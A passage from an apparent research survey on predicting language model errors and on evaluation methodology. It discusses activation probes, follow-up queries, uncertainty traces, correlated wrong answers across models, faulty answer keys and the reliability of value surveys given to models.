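Even the ratings lost accuracy on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues think more varied training questions would prevent much of this loss. They also think the battery contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

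The high scores on familiar tasks are also partly due to the choice of questions. The battery combines 63 tasks of very different difficulty, so a predictor can do fairly well by recognising which task a question belongs to. PredictaBoard's predictors had to distinguish between questions within a single test. This difference probably explains much of the gap between PredictaBoard's best scores, near 0.7, and the 0.852 that simple word embeddings achieved for GPT-4o on the battery's familiar tasks.

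### How surprising the model finds the question

A language model assigns a probability to each word in its input, given the words before it. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used these probabilities to predict errors before the model answered. It tested seven models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on figurative language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence uses an idiom literally.

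The simplest such features average the probabilities over the sentence. Mi and colleagues added measures that keep more detail. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Another measures how spread out the model's expectations were at each point, and a third measures how much each word helps to predict the next. They recorded the average and the maximum over the sentence. In another version, they measured the figurative phrase, which was already marked in the datasets, separately from the words around it.

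They reported the F-measure for finding errors, with 100 as a perfect score, and trained two classifiers on each set of features. One was logistic regression and the other a small neural network, which can represent combinations of features. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on TroFi, a set of sentences with literal and metaphorical verbs, show how much both choices matter:

| Features | Logistic regression | Neural network |
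|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed measures of the sentence | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Detailed measures, including the marked phrase | 18.3 | 42.1 |

All six scores are for the same model and task. With the detailed sentence measures, changing only the classifier raises the score from almost nothing to 20.9. With logistic regression, adding the marked phrase has a similar effect. The bottom row depends on someone having marked the phrase beforehand, which is rarely possible with ordinary questions.

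An F-measure of 0 is weaker evidence of failure than an AUC of 0.5, because it means only that the predictor failed to flag any errors at the chosen threshold. When errors are uncommon, a predictor can rank them fairly well and still give none a high enough score to flag. A high F-measure can also overstate how well a predictor works. On one dataset, both classifiers scored 97.2 on Qwen2.5 7B's errors with every simple feature. A predictor that flagged every answer would get that score if about 95% of the answers were wrong.

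### Activations before the first word of the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had generated anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

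$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot\left(\bar h_{\text{correct}} - \bar h_{\text{error}}\right),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for question $x$.

They trained this probe on general trivia and tested it on models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On other sets of factual questions, it predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence or predictors without access to the activations. It generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning problems. The probe therefore seems to track something like whether the model can recall a fact, which is little help in predicting calculation errors.

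The probe reads the activations when they depend only on the question, so it has the same predictability ceiling as any predictor that uses only the question. It has an advantage over text-based predictors because it can use computation the model has already done. If the probe predicts errors that a text classifier misses, those errors were still predictable from the question.

Probes can also predict a model's answer before the model gives it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate, and the probe for the correct option was right more often than the model on every benchmark tested. Questions on which the two probes disagree are natural candidates for errors. However, the probe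 for the correct option learned from the correct answers, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from information the model could already use.

### Answers to follow-up questions

Many commercial models do not expose their activations, so Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used follow-up questions instead. After a model answered, they asked it about 50 yes/no questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct and whether it could explain it. GPT-4 had written most of these questions. They then trained a linear classifier on the probabilities that the model gave to "yes".

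The table compares this method with five others on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (Code Contests). All the figures are AUCs.

| Predictor's input | GPT-3.5, maths | GPT-4o-mini, maths | GPT-3.5, code | GPT-4o-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Confidence before answering | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Confidence after answering | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
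| Agreement among ten answers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

For GPT-4o-mini on programming problems, the follow-up questions scored 0.79, while five other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Someone who had tried only those five could easily have decided that the errors were unpredictable. The follow-up questions had a much smaller advantage for GPT-3.5 on mathematics, where comparing the meanings of several answers already scored 0.75.

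Many weak signals can add up, which may help explain why 50 similar questions are informative when asking a model directly about its confidence is almost useless. If 50 independent questions each had an AUC of 0.55, and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best combination would have an AUC of about 0.81. Real follow-up questions add less because they overlap a great deal, but some may also be more informative than a question about confidence.

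GPT-4o graded the answers on these two benchmarks, so some of the AUC may come from predicting GPT-4o's grades, including its mistakes. This matters more for computer programs than for sums with one numerical answer. Sam and colleagues report that their predictors also worked well on new datasets and on models of other sizes, which they attribute to the small number of features.

### The course of uncertainty during reasoning

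Averaging can discard the part of a signal that matters. Suppose a model's uncertainty falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 in one piece of reasoning and stays at 0.4 throughout another. The average is 0.4 in both cases, so a predictor given only the average cannot distinguish them.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's uncertainty changed as it reasoned. They measured uncertainty at each word fragment in three ways. The first was the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next fragments. The second was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen fragment, and it is largest when $p$ is one half. The third was how strongly the probability would respond to small changes in the model's internal settings. They applied each measure to both the next fragment and the final answer, which gave six curves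 for every piece of reasoning.

Five numbers summarised each curve: its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression on the 30 resulting features reached an AUC of 0.783 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Self-Certainty, an existing method that averages the model's confidence over the whole text, scored 0.491. Both figures come from the same answers, so the difference is good evidence that averaging hid a real pattern.

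Grünefeld and colleagues also compare their 0.783 with 0.702 for CRV, an earlier method that analyses the model's internal computations. The 0.702 comes from the original CRV study, which used the same model and benchmark. Differences in how the two studies generated, filtered or scored the answers could account for some of the gap.

The signal appears early, with a best AUC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 word fragments. Uncertainty was generally higher in incorrect reasoning and usually fell less as the reasoning went on.

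On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUC was 0.799 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.550 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B and 0.519 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every combination of model and dataset, so the low scores are not failures to generalise. The same 30 features contained little information about those two models' errors on that task. The features also weren't always better than the simple average. For Qwen 3 on GSM8K, Self-Certainty scored 0.728 and the logistic regression 0.727.

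### Errors that come with agreement and confidence

Several of the weaker methods predict errors from a model's low confidence or from disagreement between its runs, so they can miss errors that the model repeats every time.

Suppose a researcher asks each question ten times and uses the level of agreement as the predictor's score. If the model always repeats its correct answers, then an error that it also repeats gets the same score as a correct answer. Every such pair is a tie, and the AUC for repeated errors is 0.5. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the correct answers vary between runs. Repeated errors outrank those correct answers and tie with the rest, so the AUC for repeated errors falls to

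$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.40.$$

The same detector can look good on a test where most errors vary. If half the errors vary more than any correct answer does and the other half always repeat, its overall AUC is (1 + 0.40)/2, or 0.70, even though its AUC on the repeated errors is 0.40, which is worse than chance. The overall AUC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test as well as on the detector.

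Agreement can also fail because two programs that solve the same problem are rarely identical word for word. If a model's ten programs all differ from one another on every problem, every problem has the same level of agreement and the AUC is 0.5. This may be why agreement had an AUC of exactly 0.5000 for GPT-4o-mini on the programming problems.

A near-chance score from one of these methods is therefore evidence that errors do not come with visible hesitation. These errors may still be easy to predict from the question.

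### What a later success changes

If a second predictor scores well on errors that an earlier one could not predict, and the score holds up on new data, the errors were not random with respect to the second predictor's features. If those features come only from the question, the predictability ceiling is at least as high as the second predictor's score.

The earlier score still describes what the first predictor could do. It may also apply to every predictor that sees only the input text, if the later predictor succeeded by using the model's answer or reasoning, which partly reflect that run's random choices.

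To find out why the earlier predictor failed, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Zhou and colleagues changed only the features when they replaced embeddings with ratings. Mi and colleagues changed only the classifier in part of their comparison. In the comparison between trace uncertainty and CRV, the features, the classifier and possibly the answers all differed, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

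In a small study, even a large improvement may be luck. The researcher with 200 questions and 20 errors might try new features and see the AUC rise from 0.52 to 0.60. If the two predictors' scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 0.095, so the second AUC would have to reach about 0.71 for the improvement to be statistically significant. The gap can be smaller if the predictors rank the answers similarly, but it must be larger if the researcher uses cross-validation or makes repeated attempts with different features.

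A successful predictor also leaves some errors unexplained. If you pair each error with each correct answer, a predictor with an AUC of 0.79 still ranks about a fifth of the pairs the wrong way round. Those mistakes might come from chance variation between runs, wrong marks, or a pattern that the predictor's features don't capture. In the Collatz study, a researcher who had found only the 001 ending could have predicted some of the base-27 network's results and attributed the rest to noise, although six more endings would have explained nearly all of them.

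## Patterns in which wrong answer is given

A correctness label records whether an answer was right, but not what the answer was. So the wrong answers a model gives can follow a simple rule even when it is impossible to predict which questions it will get wrong.

### Twenty errors, all option B

Suppose the 200 questions in the running example each have four options, and the correct one is always A, C or D. The model answers B on 20 questions picked at random and answers the rest correctly. Nothing about a question helps predict whether the model will get it right, so any predictor that works from the question has a true AUC of 0.5. But all 20 wrong answers are B. If the model chose among the three wrong options with equal probability, this would happen about once in 3.5 billion tests.

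Anyone who sees the model's answers can spot every error, because the model answers B if and only if it is wrong. Adding the answer to the predictor's features raises the AUC from 0.5 to 1.

In most real tests, B would be correct about a quarter of the time, or on about 50 of 200 questions. A model whose wrong answers are all B cannot get those 50 wrong, so its 20 errors all fall among the other 150. Predicting errors from the correct letter alone would give an AUC of 0.64, and predicting them from the model's answer alone would give 0.86. A preference for one letter therefore makes correctness slightly predictable before the model answers, but only to someone who already knows the right answers.

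Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, estimated how much information right-or-wrong scoring throws away. They built on a formula that R. D. Bock published in 1972 for human tests. It gives the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ picks option $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(a_k\theta + c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j\theta + c_j)}.$$

Here $c_k$ describes how attractive the option is in general, and $a_k$ how its appeal changes with ability. In one question whose correct answer is "the Sun", models with partial knowledge tend to choose "Saturn". Using 189 models and 31,554 questions, Fei and colleagues found that knowing which wrong option a model prefers doubles the information a question gives about the model's ability. A ranking of the models based only on their wrong answers still correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the full data.

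These results rule out the idea that models in general pick their wrong answers evenly at random. But they are about differences between models, so they do not show that any one model follows a rule as simple as "answer B".

### A preference for one direction

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, found a simple rule of this kind in a single model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eye charts with 61 copies of the letter E, each facing up, down, left or right, and asked for each letter's direction. With a prompt that explained how to tell direction from the letter's shape, the model was 98.6% accurate. With a matched prompt without this explanation, it was 50.1% accurate. In that condition, 63% of the wrong responses were "right", the direction a printed E normally faces. Random choice among the wrong directions would make "right" at most a third of the wrong responses.

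The model's correctness was predictable in this study. Without the explanation, the model read some charts almost perfectly and failed badly on others, as expected if a preference for "right" helps on letters that do face right. The preference also appeared when Hu and colleagues asked for the orientation of 16 breast X-ray images, each shown in four rotations. The matched condition of that experiment produced only about 26 errors, so the size of the preference there is uncertain.

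Twenty errors are enough to detect a preference this strong. If the correct options are spread evenly over four letters and the wrong choices are random, each letter receives a quarter of the errors on average, and the chance that any letter receives 11 or more of the 20 is below 2%. If a model put 63% of its errors on one letter on average, that letter would receive 11 or more about 83% of the time. The researcher with an AUC of 0.52 could learn something new by counting which options the model chose when it was wrong.

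### When two models are both wrong

Wrong answers can also follow a pattern without favouring a letter or direction, for instance when different models choose the same tempting wrong option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and four-option questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third for random choice. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and similar size.

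The figure of one-third assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that they attract 75%, 15% and 10% of every model's wrong answers. Two models that choose independently will then agree with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.60,$$

which is the Helm average. The models need nothing in common except that the same options tempt them. Shared letter preferences can raise agreement too, and for this reason *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat baseline and uses one that preserves each model's own distribution of wrong answers.

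In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for wrong options that many models choose by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 in their study. If the other models' wrong answers to a question usually matched, Tieman and Markou expected the pair's to match too. They then tested whether the remaining agreement depended on how similarly the two models wrote. They measured this similarity by compressing the models' replies to 100 unrelated prompts and checking how much shorter the replies became when compressed together than when compressed separately.

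Pairs of models whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Every pair answered the same questions, so the questions alone cannot easily explain why some pairs agreed more than others.

The highest agreement comes from a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is hard to compare with the 60% on Helm. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would average 67%.

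A majority vote of the 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the models had the same individual accuracies but made their errors independently, at least eight of them would have been right on about 98% of questions.

### A formula for shared error

Two models can fail the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. The chance that both fail depends on their error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

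$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the product is 0.005 and the square root is 0.065. A correlation of 0.26 then gives 0.005 + 0.26 × 0.065 = 0.022, so both models fail on 2.2% of questions instead of 0.5%.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Better model's errors that the other avoids |
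|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

On a four-option test, the chance that two models give the same wrong answer is the chance that both are wrong multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers then match. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26 and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions. If they failed independently and chose wrong answers at random, they would do so on 0.17%, about an eighth as many.

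Gorbett and colleagues studied true-or-false claims, where any two models that both accept a false claim make the same error. They tested 15 models on five datasets and read each model's verdict both from its output and from a probe on its activations. Using probes cut the rate at which both models in a pair accepted a false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from lower individual error rates, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

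Pairing models from different families made little difference to the rate of shared error. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. This is partly because a lower correlation leaves the product $p_1p_2$ in the formula unchanged.

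### Faulty keys and ambiguous questions

Some shared errors may come from faults in the test rather than in the models. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that choose the correct option are marked wrong for giving the same answer. *Jais 3* (2026) cites estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the source of the Helm questions, contain errors.

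A few wrong answers in a test's key can greatly increase how often models appear to make the same mistake. Suppose two models make independent errors and choose evenly among the wrong options, so they share no misconceptions. They take a test of 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have the wrong answer in the key. If each model truly answers 80% of the questions correctly, they will give the same answer on about 50% of the questions both appear to get wrong. If each truly answers 95% correctly, that figure rises to about 89%. Errors in the key could therefore explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found, and some of the increase in agreement as accuracy rises.

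*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for this objection. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions and 95 to graders that rejected correct answers, for example because the model had written an equivalent formula in a different form. Only 19 were the model's own mistakes. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which graders had marked every attempt wrong, so a repeated error is not necessarily a real one.

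When nearly all models give the same wrong answer, the question or its answer key may be at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreement on the other questions varied widely, in some cases falling to about the level expected from random choice. Bradley considers the seven exceptional and says that the key is usually right.

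The hardest questions in the Colombian test were hard for different reasons. Of the ten that at most one model answered correctly, four were flawed: two referred to a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two others, the errors came from the models' own tendency to pass over the correct option, "both" or "none", in favour of something more concrete.

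It is harder to show that a question is ambiguous than that its answer key is wrong. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models classify 417 papers on the pricing of financial options, based on their abstracts. The models tended to misclassify the same papers, and Wei and colleagues conclude that those abstracts are ambiguous. They did not test this directly, and tendencies shared by all five models would produce the same pattern.

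Two of their other results suggest that the abstracts were not the only cause. In naming the type of option, simple keyword matching agreed with the experts' labels better than any model did, so the abstracts apparently held information that the models failed to use. In an easier yes-or-no task, adding the experts' rules for borderline cases to the prompt improved all 11 models tested, so some of the ambiguity in that task was in the instructions.

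Other evidence limits how much faulty labels can explain. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), only 11% of the errors made by Laya, a small classification model, fell on items where two labellers disagreed, though both labellers could have been wrong on some of the others. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between probe errors on a set of simple, curated statements with almost no wrong labels, and 0.19 on the dataset with the noisiest labels. If wrong labels were the main source of correlation, it should have been higher on the noisier dataset.

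### Telling the test from the model

The most direct way to check whether errors come from the test or the model is for experts to correct the answer key and the wording of the questions, then run the models again. Errors that disappear came from the test. After the corrections in the physics study, 45 questions remained on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. One of these shows a regular error that came from the model. In all four attempts, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

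Moving the answer options to different letters helps separate a preference for a letter from an error about content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions with the options in four arrangements. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest shared pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct option (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question itself (−0.06 to 0.16). The pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original arrangement. A researcher who used only that arrangement could have mistaken the pattern for a gap in knowledge shared by several models.

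If a model chooses the same wrong option wherever it appears in the list, a preference for certain letters can't explain the error, but a mistake in the answer key still could. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), between 12% and 27% of questions, depending on the model, received the same wrong answer in all eight orderings of the options. Those errors could come from a false belief, a tempting option or a faulty question.

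Comparing strong and weak models helps to narrow this down. If models choose a wrong option because of partial knowledge, stronger models should choose it less often, as they do with "Saturn". If the answer key is wrong, the supposedly wrong option should become more popular as ability rises, with the strongest models choosing it most often. A misconception shared by the strongest models would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can identify questions to check but cannot replace checking them.

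Researchers can also keep the test fixed and change the prompt. In the eye-chart study, adding an explanation to the prompt removed nearly all the errors although the charts stayed the same, so the preference for "right" came from the model and its prompt. With the explanation, 120 of the remaining 122 errors were in the smallest row of letters, which suggests a limit on the detail the model could see. Bradley removed the question and asked GPT-4o to choose from the list of answers. In one case it still strongly preferred the wrong answer it had chosen before, so ambiguous wording in the question cannot explain that preference.

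Some patterns in wrong answers come from both the test and the models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which four models all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key listed the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. If the question didn't specify a unit, the test was at fault for rejecting a correct answer. The models' choice of the same unit, however, reflects a convention they share.

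## Finding no pattern in behaviour and showing that a model lacks internal structure

A researcher who gets an AUC of 0.52 may conclude that nothing consistent inside the model lies behind its answers. Written out, the argument is:

1. The evaluation found no consistent pattern in the model's behaviour.
2. If the model had the relevant internal structure, the evaluation would have found a pattern.
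3. Therefore the model lacks that structure.

"Structure" here means a regularity in the process that produces the answers, which may or may not appear as a regularity in the errors.

### Why premise 2 carries the weight

The argument is valid, and the data can settle premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to support because it is about how a model with the structure would have behaved, and a near-chance score contains no information about that.

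Researchers can detect a model's internal structure from its behaviour only if the model uses that structure on the questions they ask, this use affects something they record, and their analysis detects the effect. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous one did, and the analysis gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to detect. Finding no pattern is then only about twice as likely if the model lacks structure as if it has it. If only the last step were uncertain, it would be nearly five times as likely.

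In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman concludes that behaviour alone never settles whether a system has an internal representation. In his example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. If she arrives home without them, she may still have had a mental map that was slightly wrong, or she may have been distracted or found every route blocked by construction. Picking them up wouldn't prove she had a map either, because she could have tried every road or turned right at every corner.

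*LLM world models are mental*, the pulley study, relied on a version of premise 2 when it took conflicting answers to mirrored items as a sign that LLMs lacked stable internal models. But an LLM could reason about pulleys consistently and still misread one of the two versions.

Researchers can support premise 2 with a positive control, such as a planted pattern. They can also test a system known to have the structure, or argue from how the model was trained. For example, if training rewarded a model for every correct answer, a model with a working method would probably use it.

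### Changing the format of a value survey

Value surveys show how hard it is to support premise 2. Researchers ask a language model questions written for people, such as how important religion is, and treat its answers as a sign of its values. These surveys have found consistent patterns in people, but that does not guarantee they can find them in models.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the average answers from 15 countries.

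They also looked for values that the models might reveal without being asked. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions, while the researchers varied the method. The table gives the smallest and largest effects across the dimensions:

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
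|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

The first and last rows show the difference between two averages, while the middle rows show the spread among three, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Within each row, the effect depends heavily on the dimension. Ratings for power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, barely moved under any change, which could reflect a stable preference or no preference between the letters.

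These results are strong evidence that a survey given in one format is unreliable, but weaker evidence of randomness, despite the paper's title. The effects are shifts in averages, and Khan and colleagues used permutation tests to reject chance as the explanation for many of them. If a format consistently shifts ratings in one direction, that is a pattern in the model's behaviour.

The test of whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest also gives little support to the idea that models lack values. It compared country groupings based on a few dimensions with groupings based on all six, using answers that models gave as people from each country. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models and the human data. If this failure showed that models have no stable values, it would show the same about countries.

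### The missing neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that the model valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. When GPT-4o answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option, its choices again favoured some countries. When it answered on a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

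They conclude that such answers are largely products of the way researchers ask, not signs of stable internal preferences. Their experiment shows that the forced choice alone poorly predicts how GPT-4o will answer when it can decline to choose. But choosing the neutral option every time is consistent behaviour. The model might follow a rule that lives count equally and have a weaker leaning that matters only when the rule does not determine an answer. Or it might have no leaning, and the ranking might come from some feature of the four-point format. Results from the two scales alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

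Khan and colleagues say that stability does not hold in general but may hold in specific circumstances. They add that their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### Noise compared with the differences between models

An August 2026 study separated two sources of variation. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a cultural map. They asked each question with ten random seeds and in 30 wordings, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

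$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds plus their standard deviation across wordings. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

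The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, and reached 5.56. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the median for the smaller GPT-4o-mini was 0. Three further pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording.

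A model with a high ratio can still have a stable value. Suppose all the models rate something at about 9 out of 10, and their averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2. A model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds and 0.2 across wordings would have a ratio of 1.5, although its answers always stay close to 9. It would have a clear opinion, even though the survey could not distinguish it from the other models.

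A low ratio is equally ambiguous, since a model that answers "5" to everything has a ratio of 0. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this when they call the ratio a check of reliability, not validity. Measurements are reliable if they agree when repeated, and valid if they measure what researchers think they measure.

One result from the study suggests that question wording caused some of the noise. In an earlier version, a question about "the role of God" was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the survey's original wording, which asks how important God is, lowered the median to 0.95, and four other questions were then less reliable than this one.

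Still, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in the half associated with self-expression, as in earlier research. This coarse pattern is evidence against the claim that answers to the survey are pure noise. It is not yet evidence of Western values, because the map's scoring might put many unopinionated answers in the same half. Placing random answers on the map would test this.

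### The best case for blaming the instrument

If a questionnaire finds instability where a different test finds stable choices, the questionnaire is a likely source of the instability. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. Rewording the prompt changed how often models chose each value by about 2.5% of the average, compared with 9.3% for scores on a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire also predicted the choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so anyone who relied on it would have missed most of a very regular pattern.

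But averaging over more questions also makes results more stable, and each value appeared in 6,000 of the advice questions but in only about four items of the questionnaire. All ten models also made nearly the same choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, and the average human choices correlated with theirs at 0.99. So the regularity may come largely from some options being better advice than others.

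Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, avoided questionnaires by using activations. They prompted a model to show a personality trait strongly, to avoid it, and to behave neutrally. Another model scored the strong and avoidant answers. They then measured how far the neutral activations lay along the line from the avoidant to the strong ones. If the two scores were 20 and 90 and the neutral activations lay 40% of the way along, the model's trait score would be

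$$20 + 0.4 \times (90 - 20) = 48.$$

These scores changed much less with wording than questionnaire scores did. This supports the view that questionnaires add noise, but the formula gives a number between the two scores for any model, even one with no settled trait.

Repeating a prompt can also make an instrument seem more reliable than it is. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), language models rated the appropriateness of 120 written requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94), but reliability fell to 0.74 when the analysis also counted prompts and models as sources of error. Adding prompts and models improved the scores much more than adding runs did. A survey that repeats one prompt many times may therefore produce consistent results that are specific to that prompt.

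### The best case for "no stable values"

One could reply that we don't need a better instrument than the survey, because a value just is a disposition to choose similarly in situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. The order of the options is irrelevant to how important religion is. On this view, if a model's answer depends on the order, the model lacks the disposition and the survey result is correct.

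*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the related suggestion that what appears to be personality measurement may be "prompt archaeology", which reveals only what the wording activates. The evidence it reviews is mixed. One model's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, but prompts that assigned it a character could change them.

Values should also produce related answers to different questions, since someone who cares about tradition tends to show it in several answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with people in five countries and found that a model can match average human answers without reproducing the relationships between them. This is evidence against human-like values, although a model's answers could still be consistently related in ways that differ from people's.

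Defining a value as a disposition is reasonable, but it does not rule out a stable preference that something else sometimes overrides. Suppose a model prefers one answer by 0.1 on some scale, and the order of the options shifts its response by 0.3 towards whichever comes first. Its measured preference is then 0.4 in one order and −0.2 in the other. The sign flips, but the underlying preference is 0.1 in both orders, and averaging the two measurements recovers it.

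Researchers could separate the two readings by estimating a preference from some formats and testing whether it predicts the average over new ones. If it does, the model has a stable preference and the survey is noisy. If it does not, the preference does not extend beyond the formats used to estimate it. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad show that models fail this test in general, so their results are much better evidence that surveys are unreliable than that models lack values.

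### Looking inside the same model with different tools

Examining activations directly still requires premise 2, because the result depends on the instrument. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations reflect a psychological theory that arranges 20 values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. For each value, they computed a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards that value. They then compared the similarity of each pair of vectors with the theory's prediction.

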